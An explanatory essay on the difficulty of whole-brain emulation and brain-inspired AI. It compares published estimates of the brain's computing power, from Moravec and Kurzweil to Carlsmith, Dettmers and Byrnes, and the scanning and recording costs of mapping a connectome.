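# How hard it is to emulate a brain or build brain-inspired AI, and whether evolved abilities such as vision and dexterity must be reproduced

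## Emulation, brain-inspired AI and the abilities evolution built

Whole-brain emulation means building a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Brain-inspired AI borrows principles from the brain, such as a learning rule or an architecture, without copying any individual brain. Both rely on the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and in only about 1.4 kilograms of tissue. For decades, forecasters have used the same fact to estimate how hard human-level AI will be and when it will arrive. But much of AI draws little on the brain, and the success of that work is one reason the estimates differ so much.

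The estimates also depend on which abilities a machine must have. People reason, write and make plans, but they also see, walk and handle things, as apes and monkeys do. A machine may or may not need those older abilities before it can reason as a person does.

### What each kind of machine has to reproduce

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave the standard description of emulation, which is to scan a single brain in enough detail and turn the scan into software that acts as the original would. The word comes from computing, where a program on a newer machine can emulate an old games console. The program reproduces what the console's processor and memory did but ignores the electrical behaviour of its transistors. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain an emulation must reproduce and which it can ignore, and the difficulty of emulation depends largely on the answer.

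Sandberg and Bostrom separate emulation from simulation with a small piece of mathematics. Describe the brain as a state x that a rule f updates from moment to moment, given inputs I, while another rule g turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same as f, apart from a relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the inner workings match. Taken strictly, this is too much to ask, because even three connected nerve cells can behave chaotically, with tiny differences at the start growing until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, that the model's errors should stay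 smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) shows why the distinction between simulation and emulation matters in practice. Its example is a language model (a program that learns to continue text) trained only on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well enough to count as a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, however, it would most likely make something up, while an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

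Brain-inspired AI has less to reproduce than an emulation does. Its builders need only the right principles and can leave out the rest, including everything that makes one person's brain different from another's. For example, Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, proposes that early vertebrates learned from the difference between the reward they expected and the reward they got, and that the chemical dopamine signalled this difference. Reinforcement learning programs use an error signal of the same form, which a programmer can write in a few lines without scanning a brain. The hard part is knowing which principles matter. Emulation avoids this problem because a copy of a whole brain includes all of them, even those nobody has identified.

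AI that borrows little from the brain has to reproduce only useful outputs. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, and that by the end of 2024 many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them. People find such multiplication hard to do in their heads, and nobody can read that fast. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) qualifies every brain-based estimate he makes by noting that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way. The distinction between this kind of AI and brain-inspired AI is blurry, since the artificial neural networks inside language models descend from simplified models of nerve cells. A system falls outside the brain-inspired category if its builders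 keep whatever improves the output, whether or not any brain does the same.

A faithful emulation of a human brain would have that person's sight and manual skill as well as their memories, so the question of whether to reproduce these abilities hardly arises. The emulation would still need a real or simulated body to use them. Developers taking other approaches to AI can try leaving out sight and touch.

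### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and passes on a signal of its own, called a spike. A spike is an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the neuron's output fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at contact points called synapses, where a spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike. A single neuron can make thousands or tens of thousands of these connections, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026). Neurons also communicate through slower, hormone-like signals, which underlie states such as hunger and sleep and which a model of spikes alone would omit.

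Synapses both transmit and store information, and *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* identifies the combination of these functions in one place as the reason synapses are so important to brain function. They store information through plasticity, the lasting change in synapses and neurons through experience, on which learning and memory depend. An emulation with synapses that could not change might answer a question just as its original would, but have no memory of the conversation the next day.

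A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, lists three kinds of animal with a complete connectome: the larva of a sea squirt, with 177 neurons, the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302, and the fruit fly. The fly's is by far the largest, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Most existing connectomes lack the molecular detail that would show how strongly each synapse acts. To simulate a nervous system from its connectome, a modeller also has to choose a neuron model, the equations that describe how a neuron responds to its inputs. A simple model, the point neuron, treats the cell as a single point that adds up its inputs and spikes when the sum passes a threshold. More elaborate models divide the cell into compartments and track the ion channels in each.

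### How many neurons, how many synapses

Textbooks long put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, could find no clear source for that number. The usual figure is now 86 billion, from a 2009 study of four men's brains. From the published averages, Goriely reconstructed the four values, which run from 78.8 to 95.4 billion, and calculated that so small a sample can only place the mean between 73 and 99 billion. Another group later used the 2009 study's method on the brains of five elderly women and found 62 to 72 billion neurons, which puts the mean between 61 and 73 billion. The two ranges for the mean barely overlap, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Still, 86 billion is good enough as a working figure, because the estimates that rest on it are uncertain by factors of ten or more, and an error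 of a quarter matters little by comparison.

The number of synapses is less certain than the number of neurons. Nowinski collects published figures that conflict. A standard textbook gives 10^14 (a hundred trillion) for the whole brain, while another figure gives 1.5 × 10^14 for the neocortex alone, so at least one is wrong. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the cerebral cortex only about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Estimates of synapses per neuron run from 1,000 to 30,000. Nowinski multiplies by the number of neurons and halves the product, because each synapse is shared by two cells. With 86 billion neurons, the result is between 4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^15. A reasonable summary is 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

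At a minimum, the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires an emulation to have nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome down to the synapse, a diversity of cell types, at least a point-neuron model for each cell, and a time scale fine enough to follow spikes. A model that meets this standard is only a candidate, and how closely it matches the living brain has to be measured separately. The report's two editions define "whole" differently. The full text accepts 90 per cent of the neurons, while the web edition requires 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. In a human brain, the difference in neurons is about four billion, equivalent to about sixty mouse brains at 70 million neurons each.

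### FLOP and FLOP/s

Estimates of the brain's computing power use two units, FLOP and FLOP/s. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers written in a computer's version of scientific notation. The number of FLOP in a computation measures how much work it takes. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second, so it measures the machine's speed.

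According to Carlsmith, ResNet-152, a program that identifies what is in a photograph, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times more. The V100, a chip that cost around $10,000 when he wrote, can perform about 10^14 FLOP/s. At full speed, it would classify an image in a ten-thousandth of a second and train the program in a little over a day.

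The same arithmetic applies to brains. Suppose that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is a figure for running it. By the age of about thirty, it has lived roughly a billion seconds and done the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP. Forecasters often start from a total like this when estimating how much computation it takes to *train* a human-level machine, and they call a biological quantity used this way a biological anchor. These figures don't assume that neurons do floating-point arithmetic. They leave out memory and the speed at which data can move within a machine, and Carlsmith warns that either may be the real bottleneck.

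### Old abilities and new ones

Evolution built the whole brain, so "evolved abilities" needs a narrower meaning here, which Erdil's two conditions supply. The ability must be old enough that natural selection has had time to refine it, and doing it better must have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Simple communication is very old but fails the second condition, because an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it. Sensorimotor abilities (perceiving the world and acting in it with a body) meet both conditions, as does much of dexterity, the skilled handling of objects with the hands, guided by touch and sight.

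| Rough date | What appeared | Do humans share it with other primates? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 540 million years ago | Nervous systems and the first brains | Yes, and with most other animals |
| About 500 million years ago | Vertebrate eyes that form an image | Yes, and with fish, birds and other mammals |
| At least 55 million years ago | Primates' grasping hands and forward-facing eyes, which help in judging depth | Yes, though human hands are better suited to fine tool use |
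| Within the last few hundred thousand years (disputed) | Language | No |

The earliest date is based on fossils. Whether brains arose once or several times is still disputed, and *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains* supports a single origin. The date for language is even less certain, because speech leaves no fossils. But even if people have been talking for half a million years, language has existed for less than a thousandth of the time since the first brains.

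Bennett's account of brain evolution suggests that some mental abilities are old, not just physical ones. In his model, early vertebrates learned which actions worked in which situations, and the first mammals could also simulate a course of action before taking it. He offers this as a first approximation. If it is roughly right, planning is far older than language, and monkeys and mice can plan to some degree.

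### The programmer and the plumber

A programmer who works from home receives requests as text, reads and writes code, and sees colleagues on a screen. A machine that did all of this as well as the programmer would need no hands, and would need vision only to interpret images on a display. A plumber's work, by contrast, includes squeezing under a sink in an unfamiliar house, finding a leak by touch, and turning a corroded nut hard enough to free it without breaking the pipe.

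A machine that matched the programmer and everyone else who works through a screen would be human-level AI *without physical tasks*. Human-level AI *with physical tasks* would also have to match the plumber. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about the technology can still give dates many years apart because one is thinking of the programmer and the other of the plumber. The distinction between physical and non-physical tasks also differs from the one between in-person and office work. Erdil observes that teachers and pharmacists mostly work face to face but need little dexterity, whereas surgeons and car mechanics need a great deal.

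### The question and the main answers

How much of the brain must a machine reproduce to match people, either at computer-based work or at everything people do? Does it need vision and dexterity, or can it reason without them?

Some see computing power as the main difficulty. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil based their forecasts on when hardware would equal the brain's computing power. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that a brain can be copied without being understood, from a complete record of its parts and the local rules by which they change. Others would borrow only the brain's ways of learning, because the genome is far too small to specify the connections one by one and experience must therefore shape most of them. Erdil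 expects machines to take over reasoning before seeing and handling things, in line with Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning was easier to give machines than a small child's perception and movement. The opposing view is that human reasoning grew out of seeing and handling things and still depends on those abilities, so a machine without them will reason well only where somebody has already described the world in words.

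## The view that the difficulty is mainly one of computing power

Computing power is an attractive measure of difficulty because progress in AI has followed it for so long. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve about as fast as the machines available to researchers. At 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), a program could follow a white line across a mottled background, at 10 MIPS it could track a patch of grey well enough to guide a missile, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs that read print appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and those that could learn unusual typefaces from examples came after 100 MIPS. Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, criticizes forecasts like Moravec's but notes that sound ideas from the 1990s about artificial neural networks became practical only once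 graphics chips were fast enough to run them.

If the pattern continues, a forecaster needs to know only how much computing the brain does and how quickly computers are getting cheaper. In 1998 the price trend was easy to extrapolate, since the cost of computing had been falling for a century. Estimating the brain's computing required some way to convert an amount of nerve tissue into an equivalent number of computer instructions.

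### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec found his conversion rate in the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of seeing. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the rest of the brain. Each fibre covers one small patch of the image and signals a difference in brightness, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (a movement). The retina seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs also detected edges and movements, and they needed about 100 instructions for each detection. A computer doing the retina's work would therefore need:

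1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the retina's estimate gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Instructions and FLOP are different units, but the difference matters little in estimates this rough.

The first half of the calculation is sounder than the second because it compares two systems that do similar work. The second half scales by volume, which assumes that all brain tissue computes as intensively as the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he earlier scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, also considers mass, synapses and energy use, and finds that the brain is between a thousand and a million times the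 retina, depending on the measure. Moravec's figure for the retina could therefore imply between 10^12 and 10^15 for the brain.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, which is a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so the check shows only that the estimate is not absurd.

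Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec accepted is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was thinking of efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time without representing individual neurons. In *Ripples and Puddles* he adds that representing each neuron would take more computing, "maybe a lot".

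### Kurzweil's figure

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections between neurons. In the 1999 version that Carlsmith cites, he assumed 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he added two estimates using a method similar to Moravec's. Scaling up from a program that locates sounds gave 10^14, and scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, gave 10^15. He allowed up to 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to preserve someone's personality. According to Dettmers, Kurzweil expected hardware to match the brain by about 2020 and AI to reach human level by about 2030.

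Many other writers have estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates, with results between about 10^12 and 10^17. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Carlsmith points out, nearly all of them use the same method and differ mainly in the numbers they put into it. An error in the method would therefore affect nearly all the estimates.

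### Carlsmith's count of spikes

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy and tried four methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain. The mechanistic method adds up the computing needed to model the brain's signals. The functional method, which Moravec used, starts with the computing a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales that up to the whole brain. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method starts from the rate at which signals move within it.

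He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one across the same river. A builder learns from the count how many bricks are enough, but not the smallest number that would do.

Most of Carlsmith's confidence rests on the mechanistic method. Its starting point is that a process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. Carlsmith sets one budget for spikes arriving at synapses and another for each neuron's "decision" whether to fire:

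| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for all synapses** | **10^13** | **10^17** |
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| FLOP/s for each neuron's firing decisions | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| **FLOP/s for all firing decisions** | **10^13** | **10^17** |

Carlsmith differs most from Kurzweil on the firing rate, which Kurzweil assumed was 200 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but spikes use too much energy for all of them to do so. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Lennie (2003) that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, so recordings overstate the average firing rate. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's count of connections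 gives 10^14, the same as Moravec's figure.

A simple model needs only one FLOP per spike, because a spike is all-or-nothing. When one arrives, the program just adds the strength of that synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. Great precision is probably unnecessary, since experiments suggest that a synapse stores only a few bits of information. The upper figure of 100 covers complications such as the effect of a spike rising and fading over several thousandths of a second, for which one published estimate allows 40 FLOP.

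Computing whether a neuron fires takes between 5,000 and 13,000 FLOP/s with a simple point neuron model. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or roughly a million FLOP/s. That is the top of the range for this task, and Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

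The computing power needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists do not know how the brain learns. Carlsmith found that various models of plasticity would fit within the same 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and some of the processes are slow, so a program could update them less often. He leaves out hormone-like signals, electric fields and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Some of these may matter to how the brain works, but most are slower, less precise or less common than spikes, and he doubts they would add much to the total.

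The estimate also depends on how the modeller writes the program. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 10^15 synapses, that means 10^18 updates a second, which must then be multiplied by the FLOP per update. Less computing may be needed than Carlsmith allows, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each of them may be wasteful. He finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones, though he admits that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

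### How complicated is one neuron?

Dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, pose the most serious challenge to the mechanistic range. A point-neuron model only adds these inputs together, but real dendrites can produce their own spikes, and inputs that arrive close together on a branch can have a different effect from the same inputs scattered across the cell.

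Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) tested how much this adds. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. Simple networks failed, and the one that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith calculates that this network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to imitate a single cell. For 10^11 neurons that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his mechanistic range.

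When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the currents that pass through one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could predict the neuron's behaviour. This is good evidence that dendrites make that behaviour more complicated. It is weaker evidence about how much computing a brain needs, because the researchers were trying to predict every spike, and the brain may not depend on such precision. They described their network's size as an upper bound and thought that a smaller one might well exist. The target was also another model, not a living cell. Moreover, a system that takes a lot of computing to predict may not be able to compute much itself. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but could not be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a single living neuron a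 task such as recognising handwritten digits, and success would be strong evidence for the higher figures.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to require only modest extra computation. Dendrites form a tree, so each input enters on one branch and the branches meet at the cell body. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP and each threshold-like operation takes 10. A point neuron then needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own threshold, the branches need 10 × (100 + 10) FLOP and combining them takes another 20, for a total of 1,120. Even with a separate threshold for every input, the total would rise only about elevenfold. Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in this argument, which is that it compares computation per time step, whereas his estimate for synapses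 counts only spikes. A program that had to recompute a hundred or a thousand branches every millisecond could still need a hundred or a thousand times more computation than he allows.

### Dettmers's estimate and Byrnes's reply

Dettmers had reached a similar total five years earlier by comparing each neuron to a convolutional network, a type of artificial network widely used to recognise images. His estimate for the brain is 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which he calls a lower bound because it leaves out gene regulation, protein signalling and much else. He concluded that supercomputers would not match the brain before 2037, and more realistically not until after 2080.

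Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, took the number apart. It is a product:

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 time steps per second × (10,000 synapses × 5) × (250 dendritic branches × 5)

The two fives stand for the recent moments at which a synapse and a branch can still influence the result. The formula requires a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, and for every pairing of their recent moments. Byrnes objects that most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A program could work out the effect of the synapses on each branch and pass on only the result, so the numbers of synapses and branches would be added instead of multiplied. This lowers the estimate by a factor of about 250. The program could also keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of calculating all 25 combinations of past moments. Most synapses are also silent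 at any given time, which lowers the estimate by another factor of ten or so. Together these changes lower it by a factor of about 50,000.

The result would be around 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, inside Carlsmith's range, although Byrnes asks readers not to treat it as his own estimate. In December 2025 he wrote that he was more confident in this criticism than ever. His criticism of the formula seems right, since nothing in a neuron's anatomy requires pairing every synapse with every branch, but it doesn't settle whether the chemistry Dettmers left out would add much.

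Dettmers also makes a more general argument: a brain uses so much energy that evolution must have optimised it heavily, and engineers are unlikely to manage with less. Carlsmith draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same constraints. Evolution had to keep the brain small and energy-efficient, and could never restart the design from scratch. Even the best brain possible under those limits may be a poor guide to what a machine needs, since a machine can be as large as a warehouse and use as much power as its owners will pay for.

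### Estimates that start from vision

The functional method avoids these arguments about neurons, but it needs a part of the brain whose work a machine can do. The best candidates are in the visual system. Moravec's comparison is the simplest, but it underestimates what the retina does. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear and adjusts to changes in light. Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict the retina's output from natural images. Carlsmith calculates that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling Carlsmith's estimate up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

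He gives these numbers little weight. They depend on how the networks would grow from the few cells in an experiment to the million that send signals from a real retina, and the networks may use far more computing than the task requires. The retina is also unrepresentative of the brain, because it is more specialised than most brain tissue and changes less with experience.

Comparing the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina, with an image-recognition network gives much lower estimates. An efficient network uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, so it needs 10^10 FLOP/s to match the roughly ten images a second that people can recognise. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. If the network did everything that the visual cortex does, scaling up by neuron count would put the whole brain at only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s.

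The visual cortex plainly does more than the networks that Carlsmith considered, which sorted small images into a thousand categories and made mistakes that no person would make. It also contributes to movement, prediction and learning. Dettmers gives the example of seeing a plant through a window. Even if he cannot name it, he can tell whether it is young or old, roughly how much water it needs and how it would feel to touch. Carlsmith therefore treats the visual-cortex estimates as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not much too low.

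Many estimates of the brain's computing power start from vision, an old ability that humans share with other primates. In a text for the festival Ars Electronica, Moravec called rational thought a newly acquired skill, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, for which the brain is poorly organised. In his chess comparison, he likewise assumed that Kasparov used his brain at a thirtieth of its capacity. If he is right, an estimate scaled up from the retina could be about right for a machine that sees as people do but far too high for one that only reasons.

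### An upper limit, and Carlsmith's conclusion

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a certain minimum of energy, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most roughly 10^22 bits per second. Carlsmith doesn't think this conclusively establishes a limit on FLOP/s, but several of the experts he consulted were confident that the brain needs fewer than 10^22 FLOP/s. For the communication method, he relies on the research group AI Impacts, which estimated how fast signals pass between neurons and compared this with the traffic inside computers. The group's estimate was 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which he had not checked in detail.

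Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. These are personal judgements, and he warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, were less sure. A commenter on Byrnes's post quoted their median forecast for human-level AI at the time as 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, with the middle half of forecasts running from about 4 × 10^15 to 4 × 10^20.

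### Now that the hardware exists

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. He predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In 2020, the V100 chip cost about that much and was ten times as fast. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost around $1 billion, reached 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision by the company's specification, so a single chip can match Carlsmith's central estimate. Newer chips are faster. Even on Dettmers's estimate, a million H100s would supply the raw arithmetic, though they would lose much of their speed waiting for data from one another.

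Yet no computer in 2020 could do a programmer's job, let alone a plumber's. Either the brain needs far more computing power than Carlsmith thinks, or matching its speed is not enough to match its abilities. There is good reason to believe the second, whether or not the first is true.

Running a system takes much less computing than training it. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, played about five million games in training. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that a robot could carry, and then to copy the results into every robot they sold. If training a machine takes as much computing as thirty years of human life, about 10^24 FLOP on Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, then one H100 at full speed would also need about thirty years, while a thousand would need less than two weeks. Cotra's biological anchors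 report uses totals of this kind to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Computing power may therefore still limit the pace of progress, through the amount needed for training and for all the failed attempts along the way.

Memory is another constraint. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a chip fast enough to run the brain on Carlsmith's central estimate could store less than a thousandth of its synapses, and storing all of them would take 1,250 chips. Those chips would have to exchange data constantly, whereas in the brain each synapse stores its memory in the same place it processes signals. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had nowhere to store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths that his large brain simulation required, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Dettmers's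 argument about data movement is stronger than his figure of 10^21. He expected moving data to limit machines more than arithmetic would, because the links between computers improve more slowly than the chips do.

The remaining obstacle is software, as the example of the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. Even at a generous million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating its 302 neurons would take about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what a V100 can do. When Carlsmith wrote, the worm's connectome had been available for more than thirty years, but nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. He concluded that computing power was not the main barrier.

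Inferring the brain's software from its hardware may be hard even with perfect data. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, a simple chip in which they could observe and alter every part. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information.

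## The view that a brain can be copied without being understood

Jonas and Kording's difficulty with the microprocessor would not have mattered to someone who only wanted to copy it. The simulated chip they studied was itself a copy, made by enthusiasts who had photographed a 1970s processor and traced its transistors and wiring from the images. The enthusiasts needed to know only how a transistor switches and which transistors were connected to make software that ran old video games. Sandberg and Bostrom propose to copy a brain in much the same way.

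The argument separates knowing how the parts of a piece of brain tissue fit together and respond to signals (detail knowledge) from knowing what the arrangement achieves (functional understanding). An emulation needs mainly detail knowledge, in the form of a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment. For example, rhythmic firing across the brain may bind the features of an object into a single perception. Modellers would not have to find out whether it does, because a correct copy of the neurons would produce the same rhythms, with whatever effects they have.

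Copying a brain appeals to people hoping to build human-level AI because it would reproduce sight, manual skill and reasoning together, even if nobody learned how any of them works. Sandberg and Bostrom accept, however, that the project will take some functional understanding, since researchers must decide which data to collect and recognise when a model has gone wrong.

### How far down the copy has to go

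Copying a brain is practical only if details below some level don't matter, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An emulator of a games console can ignore the electrical behaviour of the transistors because computers have this property, but a turbulent fluid lacks it, so nobody can predict its large movements without simulating the small ones. Nobody knows whether the brain has it. In some experiments, stimulating a single neuron was enough to influence an animal's decision about what it had sensed, so small disturbances can sometimes have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks scale separation.

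Their roadmap lists eleven levels at which a modeller might stop:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The functions of whole brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | The average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual spikes |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules as well |
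| 7–9 | The amounts, states and positions of proteins |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, and finally quantum effects |

A modeller who works at a coarse level of detail saves computing but has to know what each brain region does. At a fine level, ordinary physics and chemistry are enough, but the model needs enormous amounts of data and computing. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the 2008 estimates for a human brain ran from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. The supercomputer El Capitan, at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, exceeds the lowest figure more than a thousandfold and falls short of the highest by a factor of over 500 billion. Data and computing can replace understanding only if the level of detail required is not too fine.

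### Recording a living brain

The 2008 plan began with a scan. Zanichelli and colleagues add an earlier step, recording the living brain's activity. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how readily each one fires or how quickly it recovers. Recordings help modellers estimate those values, and modellers can set some recordings aside to test the finished model.

Electrodes register each spike to the millisecond, but only in the hundreds or thousands of neurons close to them. To record many more, researchers genetically modify neurons to glow when calcium flows in, as it does when a neuron fires, and film them through a microscope. This can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, though usually too slowly to pick out single spikes. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

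*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) calculates that sampling all 86 billion neurons in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion measurements a second. The best optical recordings sample a million cells about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second, nearly a million times fewer. Better instruments alone may not close this gap, because light does not penetrate far into brain tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

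Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that modellers of large brains will have to infer how neurons behave from their shape and chemistry. One experiment on mouse cortex found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. The plan is to learn many more such relationships in small animals, in which researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then apply them to human tissue. The claim that copying needs little understanding is weakest here, because the modeller needs a theory of neurons good enough to predict how a living cell behaves from dead tissue, though still no theory of thought.

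### Two ways to map the wiring

To map a brain, technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it up and image every piece. Software then traces the neurons from one image to the next. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, can be only 10 to 20 nanometres across.

Electron microscopes have produced nearly all existing maps at this resolution. Some send electrons through very thin slices of tissue, while others image the surface of a block, shave off a layer and image the new surface. The pictures are sharp but grey, and show little about which proteins are present. Expansion microscopy instead embeds the tissue in a gel that swells in water until synapses are large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. Fluorescent labels can then mark chosen proteins in the same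 sample. Enlarging tissue twentyfold in each direction increases its volume 8,000 times, so a 1.2-litre human brain would become nearly ten cubic metres of gel.

The figures below are based on speeds Zanichelli and colleagues report. The expansion microscopy figures come from LICONN, a method its developers demonstrated in 2025 on small samples of mouse brain.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
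|---|---|---|
| Voxels per second, per machine | 200 million (91 beams) | 17 million |
| Machine-years for a mouse brain (500 mm³) | 80 | 370 |
| Machine-years for a human brain (1.2 million mm³) | 190,000 | 890,000 |
| Equipment | $0.5–10 million per machine | A standard laboratory microscope |
| Can it identify proteins? | Barely | Yes, those that researchers label |

Twenty electron microscopes running continuously would need about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 machine-years. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one in ten years would take about 19,000 machines and cost between $10 billion and $190 billion, excluding staff. LICONN is slower still, but that is because its developers used an inexpensive microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues think faster optics could make it competitive. Expansion looks like the better prospect for human brains because it also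 supplies chemical information that modellers need. Nobody has yet shown that it works reliably across a whole mammalian brain at this resolution.

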